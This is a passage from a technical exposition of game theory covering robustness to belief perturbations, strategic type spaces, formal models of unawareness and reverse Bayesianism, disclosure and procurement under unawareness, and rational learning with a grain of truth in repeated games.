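Small errors in observing $\theta$ can also serve as the perturbation. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave each firm a signal of $\theta$ with a small independent error, and allowed $\theta$ to be low enough to make staying out strictly best or high enough to make investing strictly best. A firm then invests if its signal is above 1/2 and stays out if it is below. At the cutoff, the other firm's signal is about equally likely to be higher or lower, so investing yields about $\theta - 1/2$ on average. This suggests that both firms should stay out at $\theta = 0.4$, but Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed that if the firms also see a public signal, the cutoff can be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on that signal.

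### Two objections

*On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* argues that in many settings the richness condition makes the test unnecessarily demanding, because it requires dropping all common knowledge assumptions about payoffs. Suppose the firms have common knowledge that demand is never low enough to make staying out the best choice regardless of what the other firm does. The first row of the email table then disappears, and the induction cannot start. A modeller with good grounds for such an assumption can therefore ignore some of the perturbations.

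The theorem also takes the interim view, in which the firms' beliefs are given rather than selected by a lottery. Weinstein and Yildiz point out that a real ex ante stage changes the conclusion. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the firms have common knowledge of high demand and that they are playing the email game with a loss rate of 0.1. If the analyst then learns that a firm's first hundred levels of beliefs agree with common knowledge, the probability of the email game falls below 1 in 60,000, because such long exchanges hardly ever happen. The analyst can then safely use a refinement. Without a lottery, the analyst has no such probabilities, and the dispute over whether the ex ante stage is a harmless fiction matters again.

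For situations with a real ex ante stage, Dov Monderer and Samet, and separately Atsushi Kajii and Morris, developed equilibrium-based measures of how close two information structures are. *Payoff Continuity in Games of Incomplete Information Across Models of Knowledge* (2025) extends Kajii and Morris's measure to uncountable sets of states. It is the least demanding measure under which epsilon-equilibrium payoffs change continuously in all games with bounded payoffs.

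### Closeness in behaviour

Mertens and Zamir's finite type spaces approximate infinite ones only in beliefs, and the email game shows that types with close beliefs can behave very differently. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006) therefore measured the closeness of types by their behaviour in *Topologies on types*.

The strategic topology allows for small mistakes. An action is $\varepsilon$-rationalizable for a type if it survives repeated elimination, where each round removes only actions that fall more than $\varepsilon$ short of a best reply under every belief the type could hold about the opponent's surviving actions. For a given game and action, every type has a smallest $\varepsilon$ that lets the action survive. Two types are close in the strategic topology if these smallest values are close for all actions in all finite games with payoffs inside a fixed bound, although the values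 may differ more in games with more actions.

In our email game, the smallest $\varepsilon$ for investing is about 0.13 for every firm that has sent or received at least one message, and 0 under common knowledge. It does not approach 0 as the number of messages grows, so the types do not converge to common knowledge in the strategic topology. Weinstein and Yildiz's result also changes in this topology, because some types have a neighbourhood throughout which several actions are rationalizable.

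The main theorem of Dekel and colleagues is that finite types are dense in the strategic topology. For any maximum number of actions and any tolerance, each type in the universal type space has a finite type that approximates it. In every game within that action limit, the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which an action is $\varepsilon$-rationalizable differs between the two types by less than the tolerance. So a finite model can reproduce the approximately rationalizable behaviour of any type, including those with endless hierarchies.

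This does not make it safe to cut off hierarchies after a fixed level. The theorem guarantees that a suitable finite type exists, but Dekel and colleagues could not describe strategic closeness in terms of beliefs, so there is no general way to identify that type from what players believe. Weinstein and Yildiz study what an observer can predict from finitely many levels of beliefs, and such an observer still cannot distinguish the email types from common knowledge. The two results are compatible because they use different notions of closeness. According to *Uniform topologies on types* (2010), the strategic topology places the weakest restrictions on perturbations that still make rationalizable behaviour continuous. If an analyst allows any more perturbations, some prediction will not be robust.

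Finite types are also a small part of the universal type space in a topological sense, much as fractions are a small part of the numbers although every number has fractions close to it. Finite types from models with a common prior are not dense in the strategic topology, because types without a common prior may accept bets that no type with one comes close to accepting.

### A finite automaton for a single game

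The universal type space has to distinguish all types that could behave differently in some game. In *Strategic Type Spaces*, Gossner and Veiel (2026) reduce it by fixing one game with finitely many players, actions and states of nature, and describing each type only by the sets of actions that survive successive rounds of interim correlated rationalizability.

In the email game, a firm that has sent or received three messages has the description

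{invest, stay out}, {invest, stay out}, {invest, stay out}, {invest, stay out}, {stay out}, {stay out}, …

The first set is the starting point, and investing disappears in round 4. If high demand is common knowledge, both actions stay in the description forever. Whatever any other type believes about demand and the other firm, its description can differ from these only in the round when investing disappears. That round number can therefore replace the type's belief hierarchy, with infinity meaning that investing never disappears.

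The same simplification works for every finite game. The sets can only shrink, so the description of a player with $m$ actions changes at most $m-1$ times. The successive sets and the rounds in which they change fully specify a description, so there are countably many descriptions, even though there are uncountably many hierarchies. Each description corresponds to at least one belief about nature and the other players' descriptions, so the descriptions form a reduced type space, which Gossner and Veiel call the strategic type space. They prove that it is the smallest one that retains everything needed to compute the surviving actions in each round.

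A finite automaton generates all the descriptions. It has finitely many states, each labelled with a set of actions, and a rule for which states may follow which. For the email game, two states are enough. One is labelled {invest, stay out} and can lead to either state. The other is labelled {stay out} and leads only to itself. The paths through the automaton are exactly the descriptions of the types.

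Gossner and Veiel also give an example that needs more states. In one state of nature, two players want to match each other's action, but in the other, b is dominant for player 1 and a is dominant for player 2. Player 1 can then be left with only b in an odd-numbered round and only a in an even-numbered round, while player 2 can be left with only a in an odd-numbered round and only b in an even-numbered one. The automaton tracks whether the round is odd or even by alternating between two states, both labeled {a, b}. In general, the pattern may take longer to begin and longer to repeat, but it always repeats eventually. This is because, although the sets can stay unchanged for any number of rounds, the length of such a pause affects what can follow in only finitely many ways.

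The automaton does not show which path a given player is on. Someone who has followed a firm's description for a hundred rounds still doesn't know whether investing will disappear in the next round. The automaton is also specific to one game, so a change in payoffs may require a new one. The method does not carry over directly to games with a continuum of actions, such as bids.

The descriptions also omit some information that matters for Bayesian equilibrium, because players may coordinate on signals, like the shared number, that do not affect which actions survive. It is still unknown whether finitely many states suffice for versions of rationalizability that restrict how a player can correlate the others' actions with one another or with the state of nature. The strategic type space does not select an equilibrium either. When the firms have common knowledge of high demand, both actions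 survive every round, and the automaton gives no reason to expect one over the other.

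## Types that nobody has thought of

Gossner and Veiel's automaton describes uncountably many types with a few states, but a modeller can build it only from a complete list of the game's actions and states of nature. An entrant does not have such a list if it is unaware that the incumbent might buy its only supplier, meaning that the possibility has never occurred to it.

### Unawareness and probability zero

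An entrant that assigns probability zero to the takeover would accept one cent today in return for a promise to pay a million dollars if the incumbent buys the supplier. An unaware entrant could not propose this bet, because describing it requires thinking of the takeover.

Neither entrant prepares for a takeover, though, so one may doubt whether the difference ever shows in behaviour. Schipper, in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, quotes a referee who wondered whether unawareness is "nothing but another name for 0-probability belief", and describes choices that tell the two apart. Someone wants to buy a firm that may face a lawsuit, and can choose among three long contracts that differ only in their clauses about it. Suppose the lawsuit would cost 20 and the buyer gives it probability $p$:

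| Contract | If there is a lawsuit | If there is no lawsuit | Expected cost to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer pays 20 | Nothing | $20p$ |
| 2 | Seller pays 20 | Nothing | 0 |
| 3 | Seller pays 20 | Buyer pays the seller 5 | $5(1-p)$ |

A buyer indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 must have $p = 0$, and one indifferent between contracts 2 and 3 must have $p = 1$, so no probability makes a buyer indifferent among all three. But a buyer who overlooked the clauses and never thought of a lawsuit would be indifferent among them, because the contracts would look the same.

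An event is null for a person if changing what they would get in that event never changes their choices. Schipper proves that a person is unaware of an event exactly when both the event and its negation are null. If the person is aware of the event but gives it probability zero, its negation is not null. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) reaches the same criterion by defining knowledge and awareness directly from preferences.

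The test works only if the buyer overlooks the clauses. If reading them makes the buyer think of lawsuits, the unawareness disappears before anyone can observe it, and Schipper accepts that the buyer's choices then reveal very little about it.

A modeller could still put every possibility into one large state space and assign probability zero to whatever the person has not thought of. Schipper shows that this fits the same choices. But it assigns zero to both an event and its negation, and the numbers cannot be the person's own beliefs, since nobody can sensibly say that they give an event probability zero because they are unaware of it.

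### Why one state space leaves no room for unawareness

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that the usual kind of model cannot represent unawareness at all, given a few modest premises. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all states. For any event $E$, let $K(E)$ be the set of states in which a person knows $E$, and $U(E)$ the set in which the person is unaware of it. The symbol $\neg$ stands for "not". The premises are:

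- **Plausibility.** Someone who is unaware of an event does not know that it has happened, and does not know that they do not know: $U(E) \subseteq \neg K(E) \cap \neg K \neg K(E)$.
- **KU introspection.** Nobody knows that they are unaware of a specific event: $K(U(E)) = \varnothing$.
- **AU introspection.** Someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it: $U(E) \subseteq U(U(E))$.
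- **Necessitation.** Everyone always knows whatever is true in every state: $K(\Omega) = \Omega$.

Suppose the entrant is unaware of the takeover, $E$. By AU introspection, it is also unaware of $U(E)$. Plausibility, applied to $U(E)$, implies that the entrant does not know that it does not know $U(E)$. But by KU introspection, nobody knows $U(E)$ in any state, so "not knowing $U(E)$" is true everywhere and is the event $\Omega$. The entrant therefore does not know $\Omega$, which contradicts necessitation. In symbols,

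$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K \neg K(U(E)) = \neg K(\Omega) = \varnothing,$$

so nobody is ever unaware of anything.

Dekel and colleagues show that giving up necessitation is not enough, although it seems the premise to drop because it requires people to understand the whole state space. Suppose we assume instead that if one event implies another, anyone who knows the first also knows the second. By the earlier steps, an unaware entrant still does not know $\Omega$. Since every event implies $\Omega$, the entrant cannot know any event.

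If we drop this assumption too, an entrant can be unaware of the takeover, but then it cannot be aware of anything else either. Someone who is aware of an event should at least know the obvious truths about it, such as "high demand is high demand". In an ordinary state space, all such truths are the same event, $\Omega$. An entrant that is unaware of the takeover does not know $\Omega$, so it fails this requirement for every event, including high demand.

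Economists had hoped to model unawareness by letting people draw too few conclusions from what they observe. In an example that Dekel and colleagues adapt from Sherlock Holmes, a dog barks at human intruders and a cat howls at dogs. On a silent night, Holmes concludes that nobody came, but Watson concludes nothing and still considers every state possible. Watson does not know that there was a human intruder, and does not know that he does not know, so he seems unaware of the possibility. However, if unawareness means lacking knowledge at every such level, the model implies that Watson is aware of being unaware of this event, which violates AU introspection.

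Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to a combination of two assumptions. The first is that every statement is either true or false in each state. The second is that if two statements are true in the same states, anyone who knows or is aware of one also knows or is aware of the other. They suggest relaxing the first assumption, so that a statement about the takeover may be neither true nor false in a state as the entrant sees it.

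Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object that the theorem imposes its premises on too many states, including states that are in a model only to describe what a person considers possible. The premises imply that an unaware entrant does not know that it does not know that it is unaware. Modellers normally represent this by letting the entrant consider possible a state in which it does know that it is unaware. KU introspection fails in that state, but the modeller never meant the state to describe a real situation. Fritz and Lederman construct an ordinary model with one real state and two auxiliary ones. In the real state, all the premises hold and the person is unaware of an event.

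They also prove an impossibility result that concerns only real states, so ordinary state spaces still fail for some purposes despite their objection. Suppose that anyone who is aware of "not $A$" is aware of $A$, and that anyone who is aware of "$A$ and $B$" is aware of both. The event $E$ is the same set of states as "$E$ and $\Omega$", so a person who is aware of $E$ is aware of $\Omega$. Since $\Omega$ is the negation of the empty event, they are also aware of the empty event. The empty event is the same set as "the empty event and $F$" for any event $F$, so a person who is aware of one event is aware of every event.

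Fritz and Lederman avoid this conclusion by distinguishing three meanings of awareness: attending to a possibility, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it. They argue that at least two of these violate the assumption about "and", so ordinary state spaces may be able to represent them. A modeller who wants to keep that assumption needs a different structure.

### Several state spaces, ordered by richness

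*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) replaces the single state space with several, each with its own vocabulary. *Unawareness, Beliefs and Games* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2007) adds probabilities to this structure and uses it for Bayesian games.

The firm for sale in the earlier example may have high or low sales, may or may not face a lawsuit, and may or may not profit from an innovation. The richest space describes all three facts and has eight states. Below it are two spaces with four states each, one describing only sales and the innovation, the other only sales and the lawsuit. Below both is a space that describes only sales and has two states. A map from each space to each one below it removes the facts that the lower space cannot describe.

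In every state, each player's belief is a probability distribution over one of the spaces, which is never richer than the space the state belongs to. A player is aware of an event exactly when it can be described in the space of their belief. If the true state is "high sales, innovation, lawsuit" and the buyer's belief concerns only sales and the innovation, the buyer assigns no probability to the lawsuit, which is different from assigning it probability zero.

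An event in this structure includes all the states in richer spaces where it is true. Its negation includes only states whose vocabulary covers the event and where it is false. In a state described only in terms of sales, the lawsuit is neither true nor false. The structure avoids the impossibility theorem because "lawsuit or no lawsuit" and "innovation or no innovation" are now different events, since they use different vocabularies. The buyer can be certain of the second without having any belief about the first.

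### Equilibrium among players with different horizons

Schipper and Meier prove in *Bayesian Games with Unawareness and Unawareness Perfection* (2013, journal version 2014) that Bayesian games with unawareness have an equilibrium. The 2007 version by Heifetz and colleagues contains a short proof for finitely many players, states and actions. It treats every type as a separate player, as in Selten's version of Harsanyi's game, and applies Nash's theorem. Each type then plays a best reply to the types it can conceive of. They add that standard arguments also cover countably many states. Unawareness therefore creates no further obstacle to the existence of an equilibrium, though a continuum of states can still cause the problems it causes in games without unawareness.

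We can construct an equilibrium from the bottom up. Types with the poorest vocabulary assign zero probability to types with a richer one, so we can find their equilibrium first, hold it fixed, and then solve for the richer types. Extending an equilibrium this way always succeeds with finitely many types, but Friedenberg and Meier showed that it can fail in the universal type space.

Players do not react to possibilities they cannot conceive of, and better-informed players have to take this behaviour as given. Heifetz and colleagues call this effect "the tyranny of the unaware". Unawareness can therefore work like a commitment, and becoming aware of more can make a player worse off.

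Another of their examples shows that beliefs about awareness also matter. Two mathematicians, Emmy and Nicolai, can each solve a problem now or later. Solving it now costs $100,000, and solving it later is free. The solution earns $180,000, which goes to whoever finishes first or is split equally if they finish together. A certain brilliant idea would also win a separate prize of $1 million on the same terms.

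If neither of them has thought of the idea, each does better to wait, whatever the other does. Suppose instead that both have thought of it, but Emmy is certain that Nicolai has not, and Nicolai knows this. Emmy expects him to wait and to be no threat to the larger prize, so she expects 1,090 from waiting and 1,080 from working now, and she waits. Nicolai predicts this. He would get 1,080 by working now but only 590 by sharing both prizes later, so he works now and Emmy gets nothing.

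The ex ante stage is even harder to take literally in these games. A player who could survey all their types before learning which one they are would already be aware of everything any of those types is aware of. Heifetz and colleagues therefore treat a complete strategy as a device for the analyst and interpret the equilibrium at the interim stage.

Schipper and Meier also ask which equilibria of an ordinary game survive if players are unsure which actions their opponents have thought of. They find that an equilibrium survives exactly when it is not weakly dominated. Suppose two players each get 1 if both choose A, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone. But if there is even a small chance that the other player has never thought of B, and so must choose A, then A is strictly better.

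### Speculation despite a common prior

In an ordinary model, a common prior prevents two people from trading when it is common knowledge that both are willing and at least one expects to gain. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper show in *Unawareness, Beliefs, and Speculative Trade* that this is no longer true when people are unaware of different things.

Their 2007 article illustrates this with the sale of the firm. The firm is worth 100 with high sales and 80 with low sales. The innovation would add 20 and the lawsuit would subtract 20. A common prior makes all eight combinations equally likely. The buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit, and the owner has thought of the lawsuit but not the innovation. They value the firm as follows:

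| Who | Possibilities they have in mind | Expected value of the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Sales, innovation | 90 + 10 = 100 |
| Owner | Sales, lawsuit | 90 − 10 = 80 |
| Each, as the other imagines them | Sales only | 90 |

At a price of 90, each expects to gain 10. The buyer thinks that the owner is considering only sales and is indifferent, and the owner thinks the same about the buyer. Each is therefore certain that the other is willing to trade, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Someone aware of all three facts would value the firm at 90 and see no gain for either side. Fritz and Lederman find that unawareness is compatible with speculative trade in their ordinary state spaces too, so the conclusion does not depend on having several spaces.

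If a common prior gives positive weight to every type, it still cannot be common certainty that both sides strictly expect to gain. The example is consistent with this limit because each side believes that the other is indifferent. Heifetz and colleagues conclude that an arbitrarily small transaction fee rules out speculative trade. If the buyer and the owner each paid a fee of 1, each would expect the other to refuse.

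This conclusion holds only if trade requires common certainty that both are willing. If the two instead submitted signed offers at the same time, each would still expect to gain 9 from a completed sale and would have no reason not to sign. Both would be surprised when the sale went through.

### A type called "something else"

The entrant may suspect that its list is incomplete without knowing what is missing. It could add one more type of incumbent, called "something else", and give it some probability, but it is hard to say what this type would do and what would follow.

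In the entry game, an entrant with a low signal expects 1.4 from entering. Suppose it sets aside a probability of 0.05 for "something else" and reduces its other probabilities in proportion. If entering against this unknown incumbent yields $x$, the expected payoff is

$$0.95 \times 1.4 + 0.05\,x = 1.33 + 0.05\,x.$$

The entrant should enter if $x$ is above −26.6 and stay out if it is below. An unforeseen price promotion might cost the entrant 2, while the loss of its only supplier might cost it 30. The entrant has thought of neither, so it cannot tell which is closer to the truth. An equilibrium also requires actions, payoffs and beliefs for "something else", which has no best reply without them.

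Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, represent a game as a collection of game trees, one for the modeller and one for each view that some player might have of the game. Their equilibrium assigns each player a strategy for every view that the player might take to be the real game.

In their example, player A can stop, which gives both players 1, or continue. If A continues, B has two possible moves. One gives A 0 and B 2, and the other gives A 2 and B 3. A knows about both moves but thinks there is a probability $p$ that B is unaware of the better one. If B would use that move whenever aware of it, continuing is worth $2(1-p)$ to A. When $p$ is 0.6, this is 0.8, which is less than the 1 from stopping, so A stops. If B does know about the move, A's mistaken doubt leaves both players worse off than if A had continued.

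Halpern and Rêgo then add awareness of unawareness. If A suspects that B has a move that A cannot describe, A's view of the game includes a "virtual move" for B, followed by whatever A believes would happen next. If A has no idea what would happen, the virtual move leads directly to payoffs that A has guessed. Halpern and Rêgo compare this to a chess program, which looks some moves ahead and then estimates the value of the position. In a war, one side might seek peace based on such a guess because it suspects that the enemy has a technology it cannot imagine. Players can also include virtual moves of their own, and may delay a decision in the hope of discovering one.

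Halpern and Rêgo prove that these games have an equilibrium too, but their theorem takes the guesses as given. A virtual move need not correspond to any real move, and the real consequences may be nothing like the imagined ones. A modeller can therefore use "something else" to represent a player's caution, but must still supply $x$ to predict what the unforeseen opponent will do.

The existence proof also requires at most countably many views of the game. It combines them into one ordinary game in which nature first selects a view, and every view must have positive probability. A collection with a separate view for every possible value of $x$ would be too large.

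Players who may become aware of new moves also cannot plan as completely as game theorists usually suppose. In an ordinary game, a player could write a computer program that covers every eventuality and leave it to play. Rêgo and Halpern (2007), in *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, point out that a player who discovers new moves along the way has to rewrite the program. A threat that was credible only because nobody could change the program is then no longer credible. Rêgo and Halpern therefore extend sequential equilibrium, which requires a best reply even at points that the players did not expect to reach, and prove that an equilibrium of the extended kind always exists.

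### Adding a type to the list

Bayes's rule explains how to remove a possibility. We set its probability to zero and increase the others in proportion. It does not explain how to add one, because a type that was missing from the prior has no probability to update. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this case in 2013, known as reverse Bayesianism. When a person discovers new types, the relative likelihood of any two old types $\theta$ and $\theta'$ stays the same:

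$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(\theta)}{p_{\text{new}}(\theta')} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(\theta)}{p_{\text{old}}(\theta')}.$$

Suppose an entrant believes that the incumbent is soft with probability 0.6 and tough with probability 0.4. It then discovers that the incumbent may be a third type, which would buy the supplier. If the entrant gives this type a probability of 0.2, the old types share the remaining 0.8 in their old ratio of 3 to 2, so their probabilities become 0.48 and 0.32. If it later ruled out the third type by Bayes's rule, it would return to 0.6 and 0.4.

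The rule does not determine the new type's probability of 0.2. Probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 preserve the ratio just as well, and the difference can change whether the entrant enters. Before the discovery, entering was worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. Suppose entering against the new type would lose 3. If this type has a probability of 0.2, entering is worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.04, so the entrant still enters. If the probability is 0.25, entering is worth 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 3 = −0.15, so the entrant stays out.

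A second difficulty arises when an opponent reveals the new possibilities. Francetich and Schipper (2025) note in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness* that the opponent may do so for strategic reasons, in which case the old ratios may conflict with the opponent's incentives. If only a soft incumbent would mention takeovers, an entrant that hears about them from the incumbent should conclude that the incumbent is not tough, instead of keeping the ratio at 3 to 2.

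Francetich and Schipper respond by applying the rule only to types that the listener cannot rule out from the decision to speak. They do not consider this a real restriction, because the original rule also applies only to events with positive probability. Part of the difficulty remains. If a soft incumbent were twice as likely as a tough one to mention takeovers, the listener could not rule out either type, but Bayes's rule would still double the probability of soft relative to tough.

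Players can also discover new possibilities by playing. In an example from Schipper's *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021), player 1 can do a job alone or delegate it to player 2. Player 1 knows of two actions that player 2 might take, and prefers either to doing the job alone. But player 2 has a third action, which gives player 2 a payoff of 10 and player 1 nothing. Player 1 delegates, player 2 takes that action, and player 1 does the job alone the next time.

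Both players behaved rationally in the first round, but they could not repeat that behaviour. An equilibrium therefore need not be a state in which play settles down, though theorists of learning in repeated games often interpret it that way. Schipper proves that from any finite game with unawareness, some process of rationalizable play and discovery leads to a game in which rational play reveals nothing new. That game has an equilibrium that the players' observations never contradict. The players may still be unaware of different things, as long as their play never reveals those things.

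### Sellers who reveal some costs and hide others

A buyer whose list of seller types is incomplete might hope that the seller will fill the gaps. Francetich and Schipper study this in procurement, where a government ordering a new weapon or a homeowner hiring a builder may not have thought of everything that affects the seller's costs. The seller knows all the possible cost types and decides which to mention. The buyer then offers a menu of contracts, each with a quantity and a payment, and the seller picks one or refuses them all.

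Suppose first that the buyer has overlooked only high costs. Francetich and Schipper prove that every seller with an overlooked high cost will tell the buyer about it, because otherwise the menu contains nothing worth accepting. If there are three cost types, sellers with the two lower costs also want the buyer to know about the highest.

A simplified version with divisible quantities shows why. The buyer values the $q$th tonne of a material at $10 - q$ and believes that the seller's cost per tonne is 1 with probability 0.6 or 2 with probability 0.4. A cost-1 seller could claim a cost of 2 and gain 1 on every tonne in the cost-2 contract. To prevent this, the buyer must leave the cost-1 seller an equal profit. Each tonne ordered from a cost-2 seller therefore costs 2 directly and adds 1 to the profit of a cost-1 seller, who is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely. The effective cost is 2 + 1.5 ×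 1 = 3.5 per tonne, so the buyer orders 6.5 tonnes from a cost-2 seller.

Suppose the seller reveals that the cost may also be 3, and the buyer's probabilities become 0.48, 0.32 and 0.2. The ratio of the two old types' probabilities is still 1.5, so the effective cost of buying from a cost-2 seller is still 3.5. For a cost-3 seller it is 3 + 0.8/0.2 = 7, so the buyer orders 3 tonnes from that seller.

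| Cost per tonne | Tonnes, before | Profit, before | Tonnes, after | Profit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6.5 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Reverse Bayesianism keeps quantities unchanged for sellers with the two lower costs, but each gains an extra 3 because they could now pretend to have a cost of 3. The cost-3 seller only breaks even. In Francetich and Schipper's model, however, quantities and payments are whole numbers while the costs are 0.99, 1.99 and 2.99, so a payment of 9 for 3 units gives the highest-cost seller a profit of 0.03 and a strict reason to speak.

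With more than three types, sellers whose costs the buyer already knew about may prefer to stay silent about higher ones. Once the buyer hears about higher costs, it may focus on those and drop the contracts designed for some of the lower ones. A seller with one of those lower costs then has to take a contract meant for another type, which may be worse than the one available before.

The outcome is very different if the buyer has overlooked only low costs. Suppose the buyer gives probability 0.6 to a cost of 2 and 0.4 to a cost of 3, and has never considered a cost of 1. By the same calculation, the buyer orders 8 tonnes from a cost-2 seller, who earns 5.5, and 5.5 tonnes from a cost-3 seller. A cost-1 seller can take the contract meant for cost 2 and earn 13.5.

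If someone mentioned the cost of 1 and the buyer gave it a probability of 0.2, the buyer would order less from the other types to make imitating them less attractive to a cost-1 seller. The cost-2 seller's profit would fall to about 4.9 and the cost-1 seller's to about 12.5. The cost-3 seller would sell about 0.6 tonnes less. Francetich and Schipper prove that in such cases no type of seller mentions the cost the buyer has overlooked, so the buyer never learns of it.

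The buyer can't learn anything from the silence either, because someone who has never thought of a cost of 1 doesn't notice that nobody has mentioned it. In ordinary disclosure games, people treat silence as bad news, which gives all but the worst types a reason to speak. Francetich and Schipper describe a 2021 result by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper that this argument fails when the listener may be unaware of what the speaker could have disclosed.

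These results do not require a particular value for the missing probability. Francetich and Schipper assume that the buyer gives some weight to the most extreme newly revealed type and has beliefs with a single peak. They also use a version of rationalizability instead of equilibrium, on the grounds that players in a novel situation have no established convention to rely on. But every type of seller in the model is aware of the full list of costs. If only sellers with certain costs were aware of a possibility, mentioning it would reveal more about their own costs.

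### Mechanisms that pool awareness

When there are several sellers, one may have thought of something that another has missed. Suppose two builders bid for a job in a reverse second-price auction, in which the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. Builder A bids 90, unaware of buried pipes that would raise A's cost to 105. Builder B knows about the pipes, has the equipment to deal with them, and bids its cost of 97. A wins and receives 97, although B could do the job for 8 less than A.

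Francetich and Schipper summarize the mechanisms that Kym Pram and Schipper designed for such situations in 2025. In standard efficient mechanisms, known as VCG mechanisms after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, participants report their types once, and payments are set to make honesty worthwhile. Pram and Schipper show that VCG mechanisms can fail to produce the outcome that would be efficient given everything any participant has thought of.

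The mechanism therefore includes rounds of elaboration. The participants report their types, and a mediator combines all the possibilities they mention and shares them with everyone. The participants can then revise their reports using the combined set. This repeats until nobody wants to add anything, and then the mechanism chooses an outcome and sets the payments. In the example, A would learn about the pipes and raise the bid to 105, so B would win and receive 105.

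In procurement, the auction with elaboration pools the bidders' awareness and gives the job to the right bidder, without running a deficit or making anyone worse off by taking part. The buyer may pay more than before, as in the example, because the auction is designed for efficiency rather than a low price. It is still an open question which mechanism would be best for the buyer when there are several sellers. However many rounds the auction runs, it cannot bring up a possibility that no participant has thought of.

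## Learning who the opponent is from how they play

The auction with elaboration depends on what the participants choose to mention. A player who meets the same opponent many times can also learn from what the opponent has done so far. The player could start with a broad prior over what the opponent might do and update it with experience. If this worked, nobody would need to know in advance which types are realistic.

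Game theorists study how players learn about an opponent in infinitely repeated games, where the players face the same one-period game in every period, observe all past actions and discount later payoffs. A strategy assigns a probability to each action after every possible history of play. We can treat the opponent's strategy as their hidden type, because it determines how they will play. There are uncountably many such types, even if we count only strategies that ignore the history and pick H or T in each period, since each of these is an infinite sequence of Hs and Ts. A prior can give positive probability to only countably many of them.

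### What a grain of truth achieves

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives a condition under which learning succeeds. Suppose that all players know their own payoffs, play a best reply to their beliefs, and hold beliefs that contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive prior probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. Then for every positive epsilon, there is with probability one a time after which all players forecast future play almost correctly, and play is close to that of an epsilon-equilibrium of the repeated game. The players need not know each other's payoffs or believe that the others are rational.

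A short calculation shows why a grain is enough. Let $w$ be the prior weight on the opponent's true strategy, $P(h)$ the true probability of a history $h$, and $Q(h)$ the probability that the player's prior gives it. The true strategy alone contributes $w\,P(h)$ to $Q(h)$, so

$$Q(h) \ge w\,P(h), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \ln\frac{P(h)}{Q(h)} \le \ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

The logarithm on the left is a sum with one term for each period. If the opponent plays H with probability $p$ in some period and the player forecasts $q$, that period's term is on average at least $2(p-q)^2$. The expected sum of squared forecast errors over the whole infinite game is therefore at most $\tfrac12\ln(1/w)$. If $w$ is one in a thousand, this bound is about 3.45, so the player can expect at most about 345 periods in which the forecast is off by more than 0.1.

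The bound covers only histories that occur. A player may never find out how the opponent would have reacted to a provocation, and the theorem allows false beliefs about this.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem also holds under a weaker condition called absolute continuity, which requires every event with positive probability under the actual strategies to have positive probability under each player's beliefs. (The condition of the same name for one-shot games compares beliefs with independent draws of types.) Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, point out that this requirement is mild in a finitely repeated game, where it only ensures that players can apply Bayes's rule. It is much stronger in an infinite game because it also covers events that nobody can observe in finite time. Suppose the opponent tosses a fair coin every period, and the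 player considers every bias of the coin equally likely. The event that the long-run share of heads is exactly 1/2 has a true probability of one but a prior probability of zero, so absolute continuity fails even though the player's forecasts for the next toss converge to 1/2.

### A list that contains its own best replies

To satisfy the condition, each player's best reply must be among the strategies that the others consider possible. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, recount an example of Kalai and Lehrer's in which it is. Two players repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma, here with these payoffs:

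| Own action | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Let $g_t$ be the strategy that cooperates for $t$ periods and then defects forever, but switches to permanent defection at once if anybody defects earlier. The list consists of $g_0, g_1, g_2, \dots$ and $g_\infty$, which never defects first. After any defection, every strategy on the list defects forever, and the only best reply is to do the same. A player therefore only has to decide when, if ever, to defect first, and each choice is a strategy on the list.

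Suppose payoffs lose a tenth of their value with each period of delay, and a player gives probability 1/2 to $g_\infty$, 1/4 to $g_0$, 1/8 to $g_1$ and so on. Defecting immediately yields at most 3 now and 1 in every later period, for a discounted total of 12. Cooperating until the opponent defects is worth 20 against $g_\infty$ and at least 9 against any other strategy, so it is worth at least 14.5 on average. Each period of mutual cooperation makes $g_\infty$ more likely, raising its probability to 0.97 after five periods, so the advantage of cooperating grows. The best reply is therefore $g_\infty$, and two players with this prior cooperate forever. A player who was almost certain of facing $g_3$ would instead play $g_2$, defecting one period before the opponent.

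Leike and colleagues note that this property fails when tit-for-tat is added to the list. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first period and then copies the other player's last action. Suppose player 1 gives probability 0.7 to $g_3$, 0.3 to tit-for-tat, and almost nothing to the rest. Player 1 should cooperate for three periods and defect in the fourth, as protection against $g_3$. If player 2 also defects in that period, player 1 should keep defecting. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 is almost certainly facing tit-for-tat and should cooperate again, accepting one period of retaliation before mutual cooperation resumes. Counted from period 3, this plan is worth about 13.5 on average, while the best strategy on the list is worth 13.1.

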